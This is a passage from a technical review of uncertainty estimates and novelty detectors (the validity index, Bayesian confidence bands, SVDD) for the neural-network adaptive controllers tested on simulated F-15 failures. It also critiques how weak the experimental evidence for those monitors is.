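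A consistent error causes a different problem. Suppose a cell has 100 samples and its output is always 0.3 too low. The steps above give a half-width of only 0.06 for the mean residual. That interval is correct if it is centred on the mean residual of 0.3, but if the software centres it on the network's output, it never contains the true value. Also keeping a running total of the signed residuals would reveal the bias.

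The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent. At 80 computing frames a second, 25 samples take less than a third of a second, during which the aircraft's condition barely changes. Successive derivative estimates may also use much of the same sensor data. If the 25 samples contain only as much information as four independent ones, the half-width should be 0.064 rather than 0.017.

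The residuals measure how closely the DCS network matches the parameter identification software. If that software consistently misestimates a derivative and the network learns the wrong values well, the index will still be small.

### Local residuals and a posterior over all the weights

Schumann and Liu set the validity index for DCS networks beside the Bayesian confidence measure for Sigma-Pi networks. The closest comparison comes from applying both to a very simple network, in which each cell stores one constant and the output is the constant of the nearest cell. Each sample then affects only one weight, and the Bayesian matrix A has no entries off its diagonal. Without the noise term, the variance of the output is

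1 / (α + βn)

where n is again the number of samples in the cell. Set the prior precision α to 1, and let the assumed noise match the standard deviation of 0.04, so that β is 625. The Bayesian half-width is 0.016 with 25 samples, almost the same as the index. With four samples it is 0.039 against 0.064, because the Bayesian calculation takes the noise as known while the index has to estimate it from four residuals.

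With no samples, the Bayesian calculation uses only its prior and gives a half-width of 1.96. The validity index is undefined with no samples, and also with one, because the t distribution then has zero degrees of freedom. A designer has to choose what the software reports in those cases, and the safe choice is to report that the output has no support.

If the residuals in a cell double, its validity index doubles, but a Bayesian band with fixed noise stays the same. This sensitivity to errors is the index's main advantage for monitoring, but it depends on measured targets, which the second-generation controller lacked.

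In a Sigma-Pi network, every sample can affect every weight, so data from one flight condition may narrow the Bayesian band at another. That is justified only if the network's fixed functions describe the aircraft well at both. With the validity index, data from one cell affect the intervals of neighbouring cells at most. However, the index is weaker at the edge of the data. A Sigma-Pi band generally widens as an input moves outwards and the fixed functions grow, whereas a DCS network always has a nearest cell. Unless the software also uses the distance or the density of data, an input far outside the network's experience receives the interval of the nearest outermost cell. Liu found that the index indicates poor fit in regions with sparse data or inadequate learning, which is a different case from a region beyond all the cells.

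### Why the index went with batch learning

*Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* (Liu, Cukic, Fuller and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two ways to train a DCS network in flight. In incremental learning, the network trains immediately on the new data point from each cycle of the control loop. In "quasi-online" learning, the software buffers data and trains the network on them as a batch. The paper uses the validity index for batches and stability monitors for incremental learning.

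The stability monitors use Lyapunov functions, which play a role similar to energy in a physical system. If the function keeps falling, learning is settling down. The monitors must be very sensitive to catch rapid changes between cycles, which is why the researchers say this method would not work well with batches. A batch update can change the network a great deal at once, and a monitor might register that change as instability even when it is an improvement.

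The validity index is probably paired with batch learning because it requires a stable network. Each residual depends on the network that produced it, and incremental learning changes the network after every sample, so a cell's record soon mixes errors from many versions. After a batch, the software can pause training, run the whole buffer through the finished network and compute fresh statistics for every cell.

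Those fresh residuals come from data that the network has just learned, so they can understate its error on new data. Predicting each sample before training on it avoids this, but the residuals then come from different versions of the network again. Holding back part of the buffer as a test set would solve both problems but leave fewer samples for learning and for each cell's statistics.

### When cells move or multiply

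A DCS network also changes its regions as it learns. When a cell moves, samples that used to be nearest to it may become nearest to a neighbour. The software cannot redivide a running total among the new regions, because the total does not contain the individual samples. If it keeps the samples in a buffer, it can assign each one to its new nearest cell.

New cells worsen this problem because the network inserts them where the fit has been poor. A new cell starts with no statistics, while its neighbours keep statistics that partly describe inputs now assigned to the new cell. Until the software recomputes the statistics, the index is least reliable in these poorly fitted regions.

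Recomputing the intervals after adding a cell helps check whether the growth was useful. Suppose a new cell takes over half the region of the cell with 25 samples, leaving 12 samples in one half and 13 in the other. If the residuals still have a standard deviation of 0.04, the half-widths rise from 0.017 to about 0.025. The standard deviation would have to fall to about 0.026 for the 12-sample interval to return to the original width. The extra cell therefore improves the index only if it improves the fit substantially. The check is weaker if the residuals come from data the network has already learned, because a network with enough cells can fit almost any buffer closely.

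### Residuals from before a failure

Old data weaken the index's response to a failure. For example, a cell with 100 samples from the healthy aircraft and residuals of 0.04 has a half-width of 0.008 for the mean. If ten samples with typical errors of 0.3 arrive in the same cell after a failure, the half-width rises to 0.019, which is more than double its old value but still a small fraction of the current error. The ten new samples alone would give a half-width of 0.23.

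This case is likely in the first-generation design, which stored its corrections by flight condition. A stabilator can jam without much change in speed or angle of attack, so the new data may fall into the cells with the longest record of healthy flight. A short buffer would help by dropping old samples, but it would also leave fewer samples in each cell.

Cells that the aircraft has not visited since the failure are harder to handle. Suppose a surface jams at Mach 0.75 and the network relearns its corrections there. When the pilot slows to land, the aircraft enters cells whose corrections and residuals both date from before the failure. The index there would initially be small, although the corrections may be wrong for the damaged aircraft. The residuals would not reflect any error until new derivative estimates arrived at the lower speed. Clearing the statistics in every cell after a failure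 would remove this false confidence, but the software would first have to detect the failure.

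## Support-vector novelty detection on the network's inputs

Clearing the validity index's old statistics after a failure requires detecting the failure. West Virginia University's novelty detector, which checks data before the network learns from them, could do this. Liu, Gururajan and colleagues (2003), in *Validating an Online Adaptive System Using SVDD*, based the detector on Support Vector Data Description (SVDD), which the university's later designs kept.

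### Learning from normal flight alone

An ordinary classifier learns a boundary between categories from labelled examples of each. Engineers can record plenty of normal flight data, but they have few examples of failures, and only of those they thought to simulate. A classifier trained on normal flight and jammed stabilators would learn a boundary between those two conditions. Losing part of an aileron might shift the data in a different direction and leave them on the normal side of that boundary.

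One-class classification learns only from the category that engineers can sample well and treats everything else as novel. Liu and colleagues chose it because nobody can anticipate every failure or adverse condition. They also expected ordinary classifiers to perform worse on the poor-quality data that a failure produces.

The disadvantage of using only normal data is that engineers can estimate how often the detector will reject healthy flight, but not how often it will accept a failure. A boundary around every possible input would never reject healthy data, but it would never detect a failure either. SVDD avoids this by making the enclosed region as small as possible. This is sensible if failures are equally likely to produce data anywhere outside the region. Real failures are probably less evenly spread, since a jammed control surface shifts the data in particular directions.

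A boundary around normal readings needs only examples that reach the edges of the normal range. Another approach is to estimate how common each combination of readings is in normal flight and flag the rare ones. This takes a great deal of data when there are several readings, and the data must contain each kind of flying in its true proportion. It would also flag hard but healthy manoeuvres, because most flight is steady and pilots seldom perform them.

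### The smallest enclosing sphere

Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, enclose the normal data in a sphere with centre a and radius R. (They had published the idea by 1999, in time for the West Virginia group to use it.) If the sphere had to contain every point, one bad recording could inflate it, so they allow each point xᵢ some slack ξᵢ for lying outside. The problem is to minimise

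R² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to ‖xᵢ − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0.

The constant C sets the penalty for slack. A larger C gives a larger sphere that includes points a smaller C would leave outside.

To solve the problem, one attaches a multiplier λᵢ to each distance constraint and another, γᵢ, to each requirement that slack not be negative. Neither multiplier can be negative. The constraints then join the quantity to be minimised in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

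L = R² + C Σ ξᵢ − Σ λᵢ (R² + ξᵢ − ‖xᵢ − a‖²) − Σ γᵢ ξᵢ

Setting its derivatives with respect to R², a and ξᵢ to zero gives

Σ λᵢ = 1

a = Σ λᵢ xᵢ

λᵢ + γᵢ = C, and therefore 0 ≤ λᵢ ≤ C

The centre is thus a weighted average of the data, with the multipliers as weights. Substituting these results into L removes R, a and ξ and leaves what mathematicians call the dual problem, which is to choose the multipliers that maximise

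Σ λᵢ (xᵢ · xᵢ) − Σ Σ λᵢ λⱼ (xᵢ · xⱼ)

where the dot stands for the inner product of two points. This expression equals the weighted average of the squared distances from the centre, so maximising it puts the weight on the outermost points. Points inside the sphere get a multiplier of zero and have no further influence. Those with positive multipliers, on the boundary or outside it, are the support objects. A point outside always has the maximum multiplier, C. Since the multipliers add up to 1, at most 1/C points can lie outside. With 800 points and C = 0.025, that is 40 points, or 5% of the data.

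In *A Revisit to Support Vector Data Description*, Chang, Lee and Lin found a gap in the original derivation. Tax and Duin differentiated with respect to R instead of R², which gives R(1 − Σ λᵢ) = 0, and concluded that the multipliers add up to 1. That doesn't follow if R is zero. Chang and colleagues prove that the dual is valid whenever C exceeds 1/N, where N is the number of points. For a smaller C, the best sphere shrinks to a single point, and the detector would reject everything else. With 800 points, this happens when C is below 0.00125, so an engineer who chose a very small C to get a tight boundary could end up with a useless one. If C is greater than 1, slack is penalized so heavily that the sphere contains every point.

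Liu and colleagues' formulas for the F-15 have no slack variables, so the sphere must contain all the nominal data, and a single corrupted frame in the recording could enlarge it. This matters less for data from a simulator, where engineers control the noise, than it would for data recorded in flight.

### From a sphere to a flexible boundary

A sphere fits most flight data poorly. In level flight, for example, an aircraft needs less angle of attack as its speed rises, so normal readings of speed and angle of attack form a curved band. A sphere around that band would also enclose many combinations that never occur in healthy flight.

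The solution relies on the fact that the data enter the calculation only through inner products. Software can replace each inner product with a kernel, a function that gives the inner product the two points would have after a transformation into another space. It never has to carry out the transformation. A sphere in the new space can correspond to a curved boundary in the original one. Liu and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel,

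K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / s²)

which is 1 when two points coincide and falls towards zero as they move apart. The width s determines how quickly it falls. The score of a new point z is its squared distance from the centre in the transformed space:

score(z) = 1 − 2 Σ λᵢ K(z, xᵢ) + Σ Σ λᵢ λⱼ K(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The detector accepts z if the score is no greater than R². Chang and colleagues point out that software can compute the double sum once and store it, because it doesn't depend on z.

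Two nominal points on a line, at 0 and 2, are enough to show the calculation. Let s be 2, so that the kernel is exp(−d²/4), where d is the distance between two points. By symmetry each nominal point has a multiplier of ½. The kernel between them is exp(−1) ≈ 0.368, and the double sum is

¼ × (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.368) ≈ 0.684

The squared radius is the score of either nominal point:

R² = 1 − (1 + 0.368) + 0.684 ≈ 0.32

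A new point at 1 lies one unit from each nominal point, so both kernel values are exp(−¼) ≈ 0.779. Its score is 1 − 1.558 + 0.684 ≈ 0.13, and the detector accepts it. A point at 4 has kernel values of 0.018 and 0.368. Its score is 1 − 0.386 + 0.684 ≈ 1.30, and the detector rejects it.

| New point | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | Accept |
| 2.5 | 0.53 | Reject |
| 4 | 1.30 | Reject |
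| 6 | 1.67 | Reject |
| 20 | 1.68 | Reject |

Far from the nominal data, every kernel is almost zero, so the score approaches its maximum of 1 + 0.684, or about 1.68. The point at 20 is more than four times as far from the nearest nominal point as the point at 6, but its score is only about 1% higher. The detector can still easily reject both, but it can't distinguish a severe abnormality from an extreme one.

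### Choosing the width and the threshold

The kernel width can reverse a decision. If s is 1 instead of 2, the squared radius in the example becomes 0.49 and the point at 1 scores 0.77, so the detector rejects a reading halfway between two healthy ones. This happens because the boundary has split into two small regions, one around each healthy reading. A very wide kernel brings back the plain sphere.

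Engineers can choose the kernel width using only nominal data. Removing an interior point from the training set leaves the boundary unchanged, so the detector still accepts that point. Removing a support object usually shrinks the boundary, and the detector then rejects that point. The proportion of training points that are support objects therefore gives a rough estimate of the proportion of new healthy data the detector will reject. For example, 40 support objects among 800 points suggest a rejection rate of about 5%. Engineers can start with a narrow kernel, which makes almost every point a support object, and widen it until the proportion is acceptable.

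This estimate is too optimistic for flight data. Frames recorded a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical, so removing one hardly tests the boundary. The estimate shows how the detector would treat another frame from the same few seconds, but it is little guide to how the detector would treat another flight.

Liu and colleagues do not report their kernel width or how they chose it. For the threshold, they suggest replacing the fitted radius with a preset maximum distance from the centre, based on how large a deviation the system can tolerate. In the example, a threshold of 0.6 would accept the point at 2.5 and still reject the one at 4. Raising the threshold lets more abnormal data through, and above the ceiling of 1.68 the detector would accept everything. They say such thresholds need sufficient testing in each application. The boundary comes from an exact optimisation, but which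 points the detector accepts also depends on the kernel width and the threshold, which engineers set largely by trial.

### What the detector examined on the F-15

The West Virginia group placed the detector in front of the DCS network, where it could admit or block incoming data. Their framework could also apply SVDD to the network's outputs. For their case study, they recorded 40 seconds of nominal flight in the university's F-15 simulator at 20 frames a second, which produced the 800 points.

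Each frame contained seven numbers for one of the five DCS networks. Three were derivative errors, the increments the network had to learn. The other four were sensor readings, although Liu and colleagues name only Mach number, angle of attack and altitude.

The detector's inputs had to include the derivative errors that the network learns, as well as the flight condition. A stabilator can jam with little change in flight condition, so a detector given only the sensor readings might miss the jam. Once the in-flight estimates reflect the jam, the derivative errors become unusual for that flight condition. The detector must therefore wait for the parameter identification software to produce those estimates.

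The seven numbers also have very different sizes. A change of 100 feet in altitude adds 10,000 to the squared distance between two frames, while a change of 0.1 in Mach number adds 0.01, and the derivative errors can be a few thousandths. Without rescaling, the kernel would depend almost entirely on altitude. Engineers usually divide each variable by its standard deviation in the nominal data, but a variable that barely changes in normal flight may be mostly noise, which rescaling would magnify. Liu and colleagues do not describe their scaling, though it would affect the results as much as the kernel width does.

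The detector converts each frame's distance from the boundary into a novelty measure, which Liu and colleagues call "probability-like". In their simulations, the measure was higher for a half-missing aileron than for a jammed stabilator. Ranking frames by this measure is reasonable, at least below the ceiling, but a value of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of failure. That probability depends on how often failures occur and what data they produce, and the detector has no information about either.

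The score is easier to interpret when compared with the scores of nominal data kept out of training. If only eight of 800 such frames score at least as high as the new one, the new frame is more unusual than about 99% of healthy flight. *Conformal* methods make this comparison, and *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes them alongside a neural-network version of SVDD. The percentage measures how rare the data would be on a healthy aircraft, but it does not establish whether the aircraft has failed.

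### Telling a transient from a failure

A brief gust or burst of sensor noise can push a few frames outside the boundary. If the network learned from those frames, it would store a correction for a condition that no longer existed. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* therefore distinguishes these transients from failures by how long the data stay outside the boundary and how far outside they are.

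Using both makes sense because either can be misleading on its own. A faulty reading may be extreme for a single frame, while a surface jammed near its usual position may produce small differences that last for the rest of the flight. A simple way to combine them would be to add up the amount by which each frame's score exceeds R² and declare a failure when the total reaches 2. In the two-point example, a steady reading of 2.5 would take ten frames to reach that total and a reading of 4 would take three. Because the score has a ceiling, even the most extreme reading could not trigger the alarm in fewer than two frames.

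At 20 frames a second, ten frames last half a second. An aircraft rolling at 30 degrees a second would roll 15 degrees before the network began to learn. Running the detector at 80 frames a second, the rate of the F-15's flight computers, would cut the wait to an eighth of a second, but the detector would then count a quarter-second gust as a failure. The software has to wait as long as the physical disturbance lasts, so faster sampling helps only where noise is the problem.

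The software can also buffer the frames that arrive while it is deciding, so that the network can learn from them as soon as the detector declares a failure. Discarding these frames would lose the network's first data on the damaged aircraft. Buffering suits quasi-online learning, which already works in batches, better than incremental learning.

### The cost of computing the boundary

Finding the multipliers takes a lot of computation when the data set is large, because the calculation involves every pair of points. Liu gives the usual complexity as O(n³), meaning it grows with the cube of the number of points. Her dissertation presents a "decompose and combine" strategy that reduces it to O(n^(3/2) log n), and she credits this with making the detector feasible in real time.

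For 800 points, n³ is 512 million and n^(3/2) log n is about 220,000, using base-2 logarithms. These figures leave out constant factors, so their ratio isn't the actual gain in speed, but they show how each method's running time grows with the amount of data. Ten times as much data would multiply the first figure by 1,000 and the second by a little over 40.

Judging by the name, the method divides the data into groups, describes each group separately and then combines the results. Most of the saving in computation would come from the division. Twenty groups of 40 points need 20 × 40³, or 1.28 million, units of work, a four-hundredth of the work needed to treat all 800 points together. Software could then discard the interior points of each group and build the final boundary from the remaining support objects. However, a point can lie inside the sphere around its own group and still belong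 on the boundary of the whole set, so the software would have to check the discarded points against the final boundary or accept an approximation.

The faster method saves time in computing the boundary. Checking a new frame already takes little computation. With 50 support objects and 20 frames a second, the detector would evaluate 1,000 kernels a second. Engineers can compute the boundary on the ground from recorded nominal flight, however long that takes, so the faster method matters in the air only if the software has to recompute the boundary during the flight.

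### Blocking novelty and learning from it

A network meant to learn from damage has to receive novel data. If the detector blocked everything outside the nominal boundary, the DCS network could not adapt after a stabilator jammed and would go on supplying corrections for the healthy aircraft. The 2004 design by Liu and colleagues only partly resolves this conflict. They call for a correct diagnosis followed by "blocking/permitting" of novel data, and describe "novel" as meaning "abnormal or unreliable". Data from a damaged aircraft are abnormal but may be reliable, and the network needs them to adapt.

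In *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, the detector blocks only transients. If the novelty persists, the network learns from the data while the stability monitors or the validity index track how well the learning is going. The researchers acknowledge that the true effect of a disturbance may emerge only after the network has trained on it, so they want monitoring on several time scales, with immediate checks after each learning step and buffered data to reveal longer-lasting failures.

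Using duration works well for gusts and noise, but it can't distinguish a damaged aircraft from a broken sensor. Suppose an angle-of-attack sensor gets stuck reading two degrees too high. The data are novel and persistent, so the detector would accept them. The network could then learn the wrong corrections well enough to satisfy both the stability monitors and the validity index. Comparing redundant sensors could expose the fault, but SVDD doesn't make that comparison.

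The rule could also miss real damage. Derivative estimates are good mainly while the control surfaces are moving, so the useful evidence of damage may come in short bursts separated by steady flight. A detector that requires ten novel frames in a row might reject each burst as a transient.

Another safeguard in the 2004 framework eases the conflict. Separate safety monitors between the network and the controller block unsafe gain adjustments. The software can therefore let the network learn from doubtful data without letting the result move the control surfaces, much as NASA did in the 2003 flights. Meanwhile, the aircraft must fly without the new corrections, so someone must decide how long to wait. *Stability monitoring and analysis of online learning neural networks* (Yerramalla, 2005) derives a method that could help by predicting, from the size of a disturbance, how many learning cycles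 the network will need to become stable again. If the network took much longer than predicted, that would be a reason to keep its output from the controller.

Even when the detector correctly admits data from a damaged aircraft, it compares them with healthy flight. Every later frame may lie outside the boundary, which makes new transients hard to spot. In the two-point example, if damage moved the ordinary readings to 6, they would already score 1.67, and a glitch that sent a reading to 20 would raise the score by only about 0.02.

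Redrawing the boundary around the damaged aircraft's data would restore the contrast, and Liu's faster calculation would be most useful here. Senaratne has since proposed a related use of one-class boundaries, in which new data beginning to fall outside them would signal that a neural network may need retraining. In flight, though, the software would have only a few seconds of data from which to draw the new boundary. If the aircraft was oscillating during those seconds, the boundary would enclose the oscillation too.

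## How the estimates behaved in simulated failures

Researchers tested all three estimates on simulated F-15 failures, and each moved in the direction its designers expected. Error bars widened when a control surface jammed, novelty scores rose, and the validity index was large where the network had learned badly. The experiments were small, with five failure runs across three papers from 2004 and 2005, and the researchers didn't report how often an estimate was right.

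### A jammed surface and a failed canard

Gupta and Schumann tested the Confidence Tool on a Simulink model of the second-generation controller. They show three runs, each with a pilot command at 1.5 seconds. In the first run, the aircraft was healthy, and the network produced a small output to make up for inaccuracies in the controller's model of the aircraft. The band around that output widened while the network adapted, then narrowed as learning settled.

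In the other two runs, a control surface stuck at the moment of the command, at a different angle each time. Gupta and Schumann do not name the surface or give the angles. The network had to produce a much larger output to counteract the damage, and the band was much wider than on the healthy aircraft. One of the failures brought the aircraft close to its stability limit. In that run, the network's output oscillated widely and the band was very wide, which Gupta and Schumann take as a clear indication of how close the limit was.

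A pilot command widens the band even without a failure, so comparing a jammed aircraft under command with a healthy one in steady flight would have exaggerated the effect of the failure. The command came at the same moment in every run, including the healthy one, so the extra width presumably comes from the failure.

The comparison between the two failures is much weaker evidence. With only two failures, the band had an even chance of being wider in the worse one by luck. Anyone looking at the network's output or flying in the aircraft would also have noticed the large waves. The band would add information if it widened before the waves began, but Gupta and Schumann do not discuss which came first.

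It is also slightly unclear what they plotted. They label the dashed lines "error bars (variance)" and write that the true value lies between them with 95% probability. If the lines were one standard deviation from the output instead of 1.96, the band would contain the true value only about 68% of the time, even if all its assumptions held.

The following year Gupta and colleagues moved to the Dryden F-15 simulator, which runs in real time and has a cockpit. The run began at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 with a healthy aircraft and a narrow band, and then a canard failed. At about the same time the pilot began a series of doublets, moving the stick one way and then the other. These inputs made the failure apparent and caused the network to adapt, and the band widened substantially. Later doublets still caused some adaptation, but the band was much narrower by then, which Gupta and colleagues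 call "a clear indication" that the network was successfully learning to cope.

That may be right, but the run is equally consistent with the band narrowing because the network had more data. Each doublet adds samples of the same kind of manoeuvre, and under the basic Bayesian formula, more samples narrow the band whether or not the output is approaching the correct value. The researchers could have separated the two explanations with one more run, switching learning off after the failure and repeating the doublets while the tool went on counting samples. The network could not have improved in that run, so any narrowing of the band would have reflected the amount of data.

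The same study had most of what such a test needs. In separate work on handling qualities, the team varied the gain of the canard failure from −0.5 to 2 and compared runs with the network on and off. But they show the confidence band for only one canard failure and do not give its gain.

Jacklin's 2006 slides also show a result for a left stabilator failure of two degrees, though it is unclear from them whether the result came from the aircraft or the simulator. The slide shows a confidence metric for the pitch axis, labeled "high confidence", beside the conventional controller's errors, labeled "small control errors". This agreement is reassuring, but a metric that always agreed with the errors would be redundant, because the controller already computes them. The slide does not include a case where the two disagreed, which would be more informative.

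### Two ten-second flights for the novelty detector

Liu and colleagues drew the boundary around the 800 points from a single healthy flight, then tested two failures in the NASA-WVU simulator. Each run lasted about ten seconds, or 200 frames, with the failure at frame 100. In one run the left stabilator locked at +3 degrees, and in the other the right aileron lost half its surface.

In both runs the detector's novelty measures were highest after frame 100, and they were higher for the damaged aileron than for the locked stabilator. Liu and colleagues consider the missing surface the more substantial damage, so they interpret the higher measures as a sign that the detector responds to severity. They give no independent measure of severity, such as how much pitch or roll control the aircraft had lost. The F-15's stabilators provide much of its pitch and roll control, so the aileron damage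 isn't obviously more severe. With only two failures, the expected order could also occur by chance, as with the two jammed surfaces in Simulink.

They report that "a large portion" of the data from the aileron failure fell outside the boundary. The exact share matters a great deal if the detector declares a failure only after a run of novel frames. Suppose it needs ten in a row, and each frame falls outside independently of the others. If 95% of frames are outside, a run of ten is almost certain within the five seconds after the failure. If 60% are outside, the chance is only about one in five. Real frames resemble their neighbours, so long runs are more likely than in this example, but "a large portion" is still too imprecise to give a detection rate.

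For comparison, the four stability monitors spiked at frame 100 in both runs. They returned to near zero within about 50 frames after the stabilator jammed but took longer after the aileron failure.

The spike at frame 100 appears surprisingly quickly. The DCS network has nothing new to learn until the parameter identification software updates its estimates, which took about four seconds in the 2003 flight example. A delay that long would take up 80 of the 100 frames after the failure. Perhaps the control surfaces were already moving enough in the simulation to give good estimates, or the simulator supplied estimates faster than the aircraft could have. The novelty detector used the same derivative errors, so its response would also be unrealistically fast if the simulator was.

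Another team would have trouble repeating this experiment exactly. Liu and colleagues leave one sensor input unnamed and do not describe what the simulated pilot was doing in the healthy run or the failure runs. If the manoeuvres differed, some of the novelty could have come from the flying rather than the damage. A second healthy flight, with manoeuvres unlike those in the training data, would have shown how much came from the flying.

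Later work tested the detector on transients as well as failures. *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller* concludes that the detector filters out transients effectively and detects failures. Liu's dissertation also concludes that it detects failures accurately and in real time.

### The validity index and its own ingredients

The researchers' claims about the validity index concern the network's learning, not the failure itself. The 2006 paper tests the index and the stability monitors on two simulated failure modes and concludes that these lightweight techniques "supply sufficient evidence for an insightful validation". Liu concludes more specifically that the index effectively indicates poor fit where data are sparse or learning is inadequate.

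Part of her finding follows from the formula, which gives a large index wherever a cell has few samples or large residuals. Finding a high index in such cells therefore confirms little more than that the software computes the index correctly.

A stronger test would compare the index with an error that was not used to compute it. A simulator can provide one because it contains the true derivatives of the simulated aircraft, healthy or damaged. Engineers could rank the cells by index, then by how far the network's output was from the true derivative. If the ten least accurate cells in a network of 100 were mostly among the 20 with the largest index, the index would be useful to a pilot or a supervising program even if its 95% level was wrong. The test would also reveal errors that the network had learned from the parameter identification software and that do not appear in the residuals.

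### The results side by side

| Source and estimate | Simulator | Failure and timing | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Schumann, Confidence Tool | Simulink F-15 model | None; pilot command at 1.5 s | One run | Band widened during adaptation, then narrowed |
| Gupta and Schumann, Confidence Tool | Simulink F-15 model | Unnamed surface stuck at 1.5 s | Two runs, at different angles | Much wider band; very wide near the stability limit |
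| Gupta and colleagues, Confidence Tool | Dryden F-15 simulator | Canard failure at 20,000 feet and Mach 0.75 | One run | Band widened, then was narrower during later doublets |
| Jacklin, Confidence Tool | Dryden simulator or the aircraft itself | Left stabilator failure of two degrees | One plot | High confidence beside small control errors |
| Liu and colleagues, novelty detector | NASA-WVU F-15 simulator | Left stabilator locked at +3 degrees from frame 100 | One run of 200 frames | Novelty rose after the failure |
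| Liu and colleagues, novelty detector | NASA-WVU F-15 simulator | Half of right aileron missing from frame 100 | One run of 200 frames | Novelty rose further than for the stabilator |
| *Monitoring techniques for an online neuro-adaptive controller*, validity index | F-15 simulator | Two failure modes | Batch learning | Authors report enough evidence for an insightful validation |

The table cannot show which estimate is best, because the Confidence Tool ran with second-generation networks and the other two with first-generation ones, and the failures differ from row to row. A ranking would not mean much anyway, since the estimates measure different things. Comparing how often they agreed on the same failure would have been more useful, but no single network in these tests carried all three.

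The researchers' conclusions vary in how far they go beyond these runs. In a two-page paper, Gupta and Schumann say only that their tool helps to establish reliability and that proper V&V will need many others. Gupta and colleagues describe their work as ongoing. Liu and colleagues go further. When discussing their plots, they call the detector "reasonably effective and accurate", which seems fair for two detected failures. At the end of the paper, they say it successfully separated faulty behaviour from normal events in real time, and they expect it to succeed with other online learners because of its "observed efficiency and scalability". But they tested it on data for only one of the five DCS networks, and they give no computing times.

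### How often the bands contained the truth

Neither of the two Confidence Tool papers gives a count of how often the 95% band contained the true value. Nobody could make that count in flight for the second-generation network, because the correct output is unknown. The network is meant to cancel the error in the controller's simplified model of the aircraft. The simulator contains the full model, including the damage, so engineers could use it to calculate the correct output at any moment and check whether it lay inside the band.

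This would not have taken long. Suppose they simulated 100 different failures for ten seconds each, about 17 minutes of flight in total, and checked the band once in each run, at a random moment after the failure. A well-calibrated band would usually contain the true value in 91 to 99 of the runs, while a band that covered only 80% would contain it in about 80. The Dryden simulator would have needed a pilot and an operator, but the Simulink model could have run the failures with scripted pilot commands.

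Checking many moments in the same run would add less information than it seems to, because the band and the error both change slowly. Averaging over a whole flight could also hide failures of the band. Over a ten-minute flight, a band that missed the true value for the first 20 seconds after a failure and contained it the rest of the time would have almost 97% coverage. That exceeds its 95% target, even though the band was wrong throughout the period when the pilot most needed it. Coverage in the first seconds after a failure therefore has to be reported separately.

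### False alarms and missed failures

For the novelty detector, the matching figures are its false-alarm rate and its missed-failure rate, which engineers have to measure at the same threshold. Liu and colleagues report neither.

The failure runs contain a little evidence on false alarms. Each began with 100 frames of healthy flight, giving a total of 200 healthy frames, or ten seconds, that the detector had not trained on. Even if it accepted all of them, the true rejection rate could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or about one frame every three seconds. That limit assumes the frames were independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so it should be higher. Requiring several novel frames in a row would reduce the number of alarms, but measuring the reduction would take much more flying. To demonstrate fewer than one false alarm an hour at the same confidence level,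 the detector would need three hours of healthy flight without any.

There is even less evidence on missed failures. Novelty rose in both simulated failures, but even if both count as detected, a detector that catches only half of all failures would catch two out of two a quarter of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector catches at least 95% of failures would take 59 detections in a row on a representative sample of possible failures. Although no one can draw such a sample for all possible damage to an aircraft, engineers could have varied the jam angle, the amount of missing surface, the speed and the altitude to find the smallest failures the detector could catch. This matters for an adaptive controller because a small failure may need no adaptation.

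The three papers also do not give a detection delay. A learning controller may have only a few seconds to adapt, so a monitor that takes one second to respond uses up much of that time. For the Confidence Tool, the delay also depends on the pilot's stick inputs. In the Dryden run, the doublets made the canard failure apparent, and it is unclear how long the band would have stayed narrow if the pilot had kept the stick still.

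### One run of a process that varies

Simulated failures are easy to repeat with small changes, which is useful here because learning may not converge to the same solution each time, as Jacklin and colleagues warn. Gupta, Schumann and several of their co-authors on the 2005 paper helped to write that warning, so they knew about the problem. A single run uses one set of starting weights and one pilot's inputs. With the same canard failure but different starting weights, the band might have narrowed sooner, later or around the wrong value. Twenty repetitions would have given some idea of which of these outcomes was likely.

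The researchers also do not state how much noise the simulated sensors had, if any. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that real flight is noisy. A boundary drawn around clean simulated data will be tighter than one drawn around noisy data, so it will catch small failures more easily in the simulator and raise more false alarms in the air. With the Confidence Tool, the risk is that the noise setting is wrong. An engineer who adds the noise to a simulation can give the tool its exact value, which isn't possible in flight tests. A tougher test would have set the assumed noise to half or double the true value and measured how much the coverage changed.

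The simulator's fidelity to the aircraft matters for the same reason. Jacklin ranks simulations by fidelity, placing desktop Simulink models at the bottom and rating a cockpit connected to real flight hardware medium-high. The Dryden simulator could connect to such hardware, but Gupta and colleagues do not mention doing so for the canard run. The West Virginia team call their own simulator high-fidelity.

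A simulator can leave out problems like the mix-up over engine nozzles in the first-generation flights, which meant that even the healthy F-15 needed corrections. If a novelty detector had learned its boundary from a simulated aircraft that matched the fixed network, the derivative errors in its training data would have been close to zero. It would then probably have classed the real, undamaged aircraft as novel once it received good derivative estimates, and two successful simulator runs would not have revealed this problem.

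### A simpler alarm to compare them with

None of the three papers compares its estimate with a threshold on tracking error, which the second-generation controller already computes. That controller's network adapts to a failure only after the failure produces some tracking error. An alarm triggered by a fixed error limit might well have caught all three failures in the Confidence Tool papers, with a few lines of code and no assumptions about prior distributions. The floating limiter that flew on the F-15 would have been another obvious comparison.

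The novelty detector has an even closer alternative, which is to put a separate limit on each of the three derivative errors among its inputs. These errors already measure how far the aircraft has departed from its healthy behaviour. SVDD can also detect unusual combinations, such as a derivative error that would be normal at one speed but is abnormal at another. That could be valuable, but a test can only show it by including failures of that kind. A failure such as a stabilator locked three degrees out or half an aileron missing may be large enough for the separate limits to catch.

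To compare the Confidence Tool fairly with an alarm based on tracking error, engineers would first adjust both to give the same number of false alarms on healthy flights, then measure which detected each failure sooner. If the Confidence Tool warned a second earlier, that would be a strong argument for it.

The tool might also detect a fault that hardly shows in the tracking error. A conventional feedback controller can counteract a wrong correction from the network and keep the aircraft close to its intended response. Engineers could have created this situation by corrupting some of the network's weights on a healthy simulated aircraft. Either result would also have revealed something about how the tool works, because a band from the basic formula would have stayed the same until the inputs began to shift, while a tool that tracked changes in the weights would have responded at once.

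## When an estimate reassures or alarms wrongly

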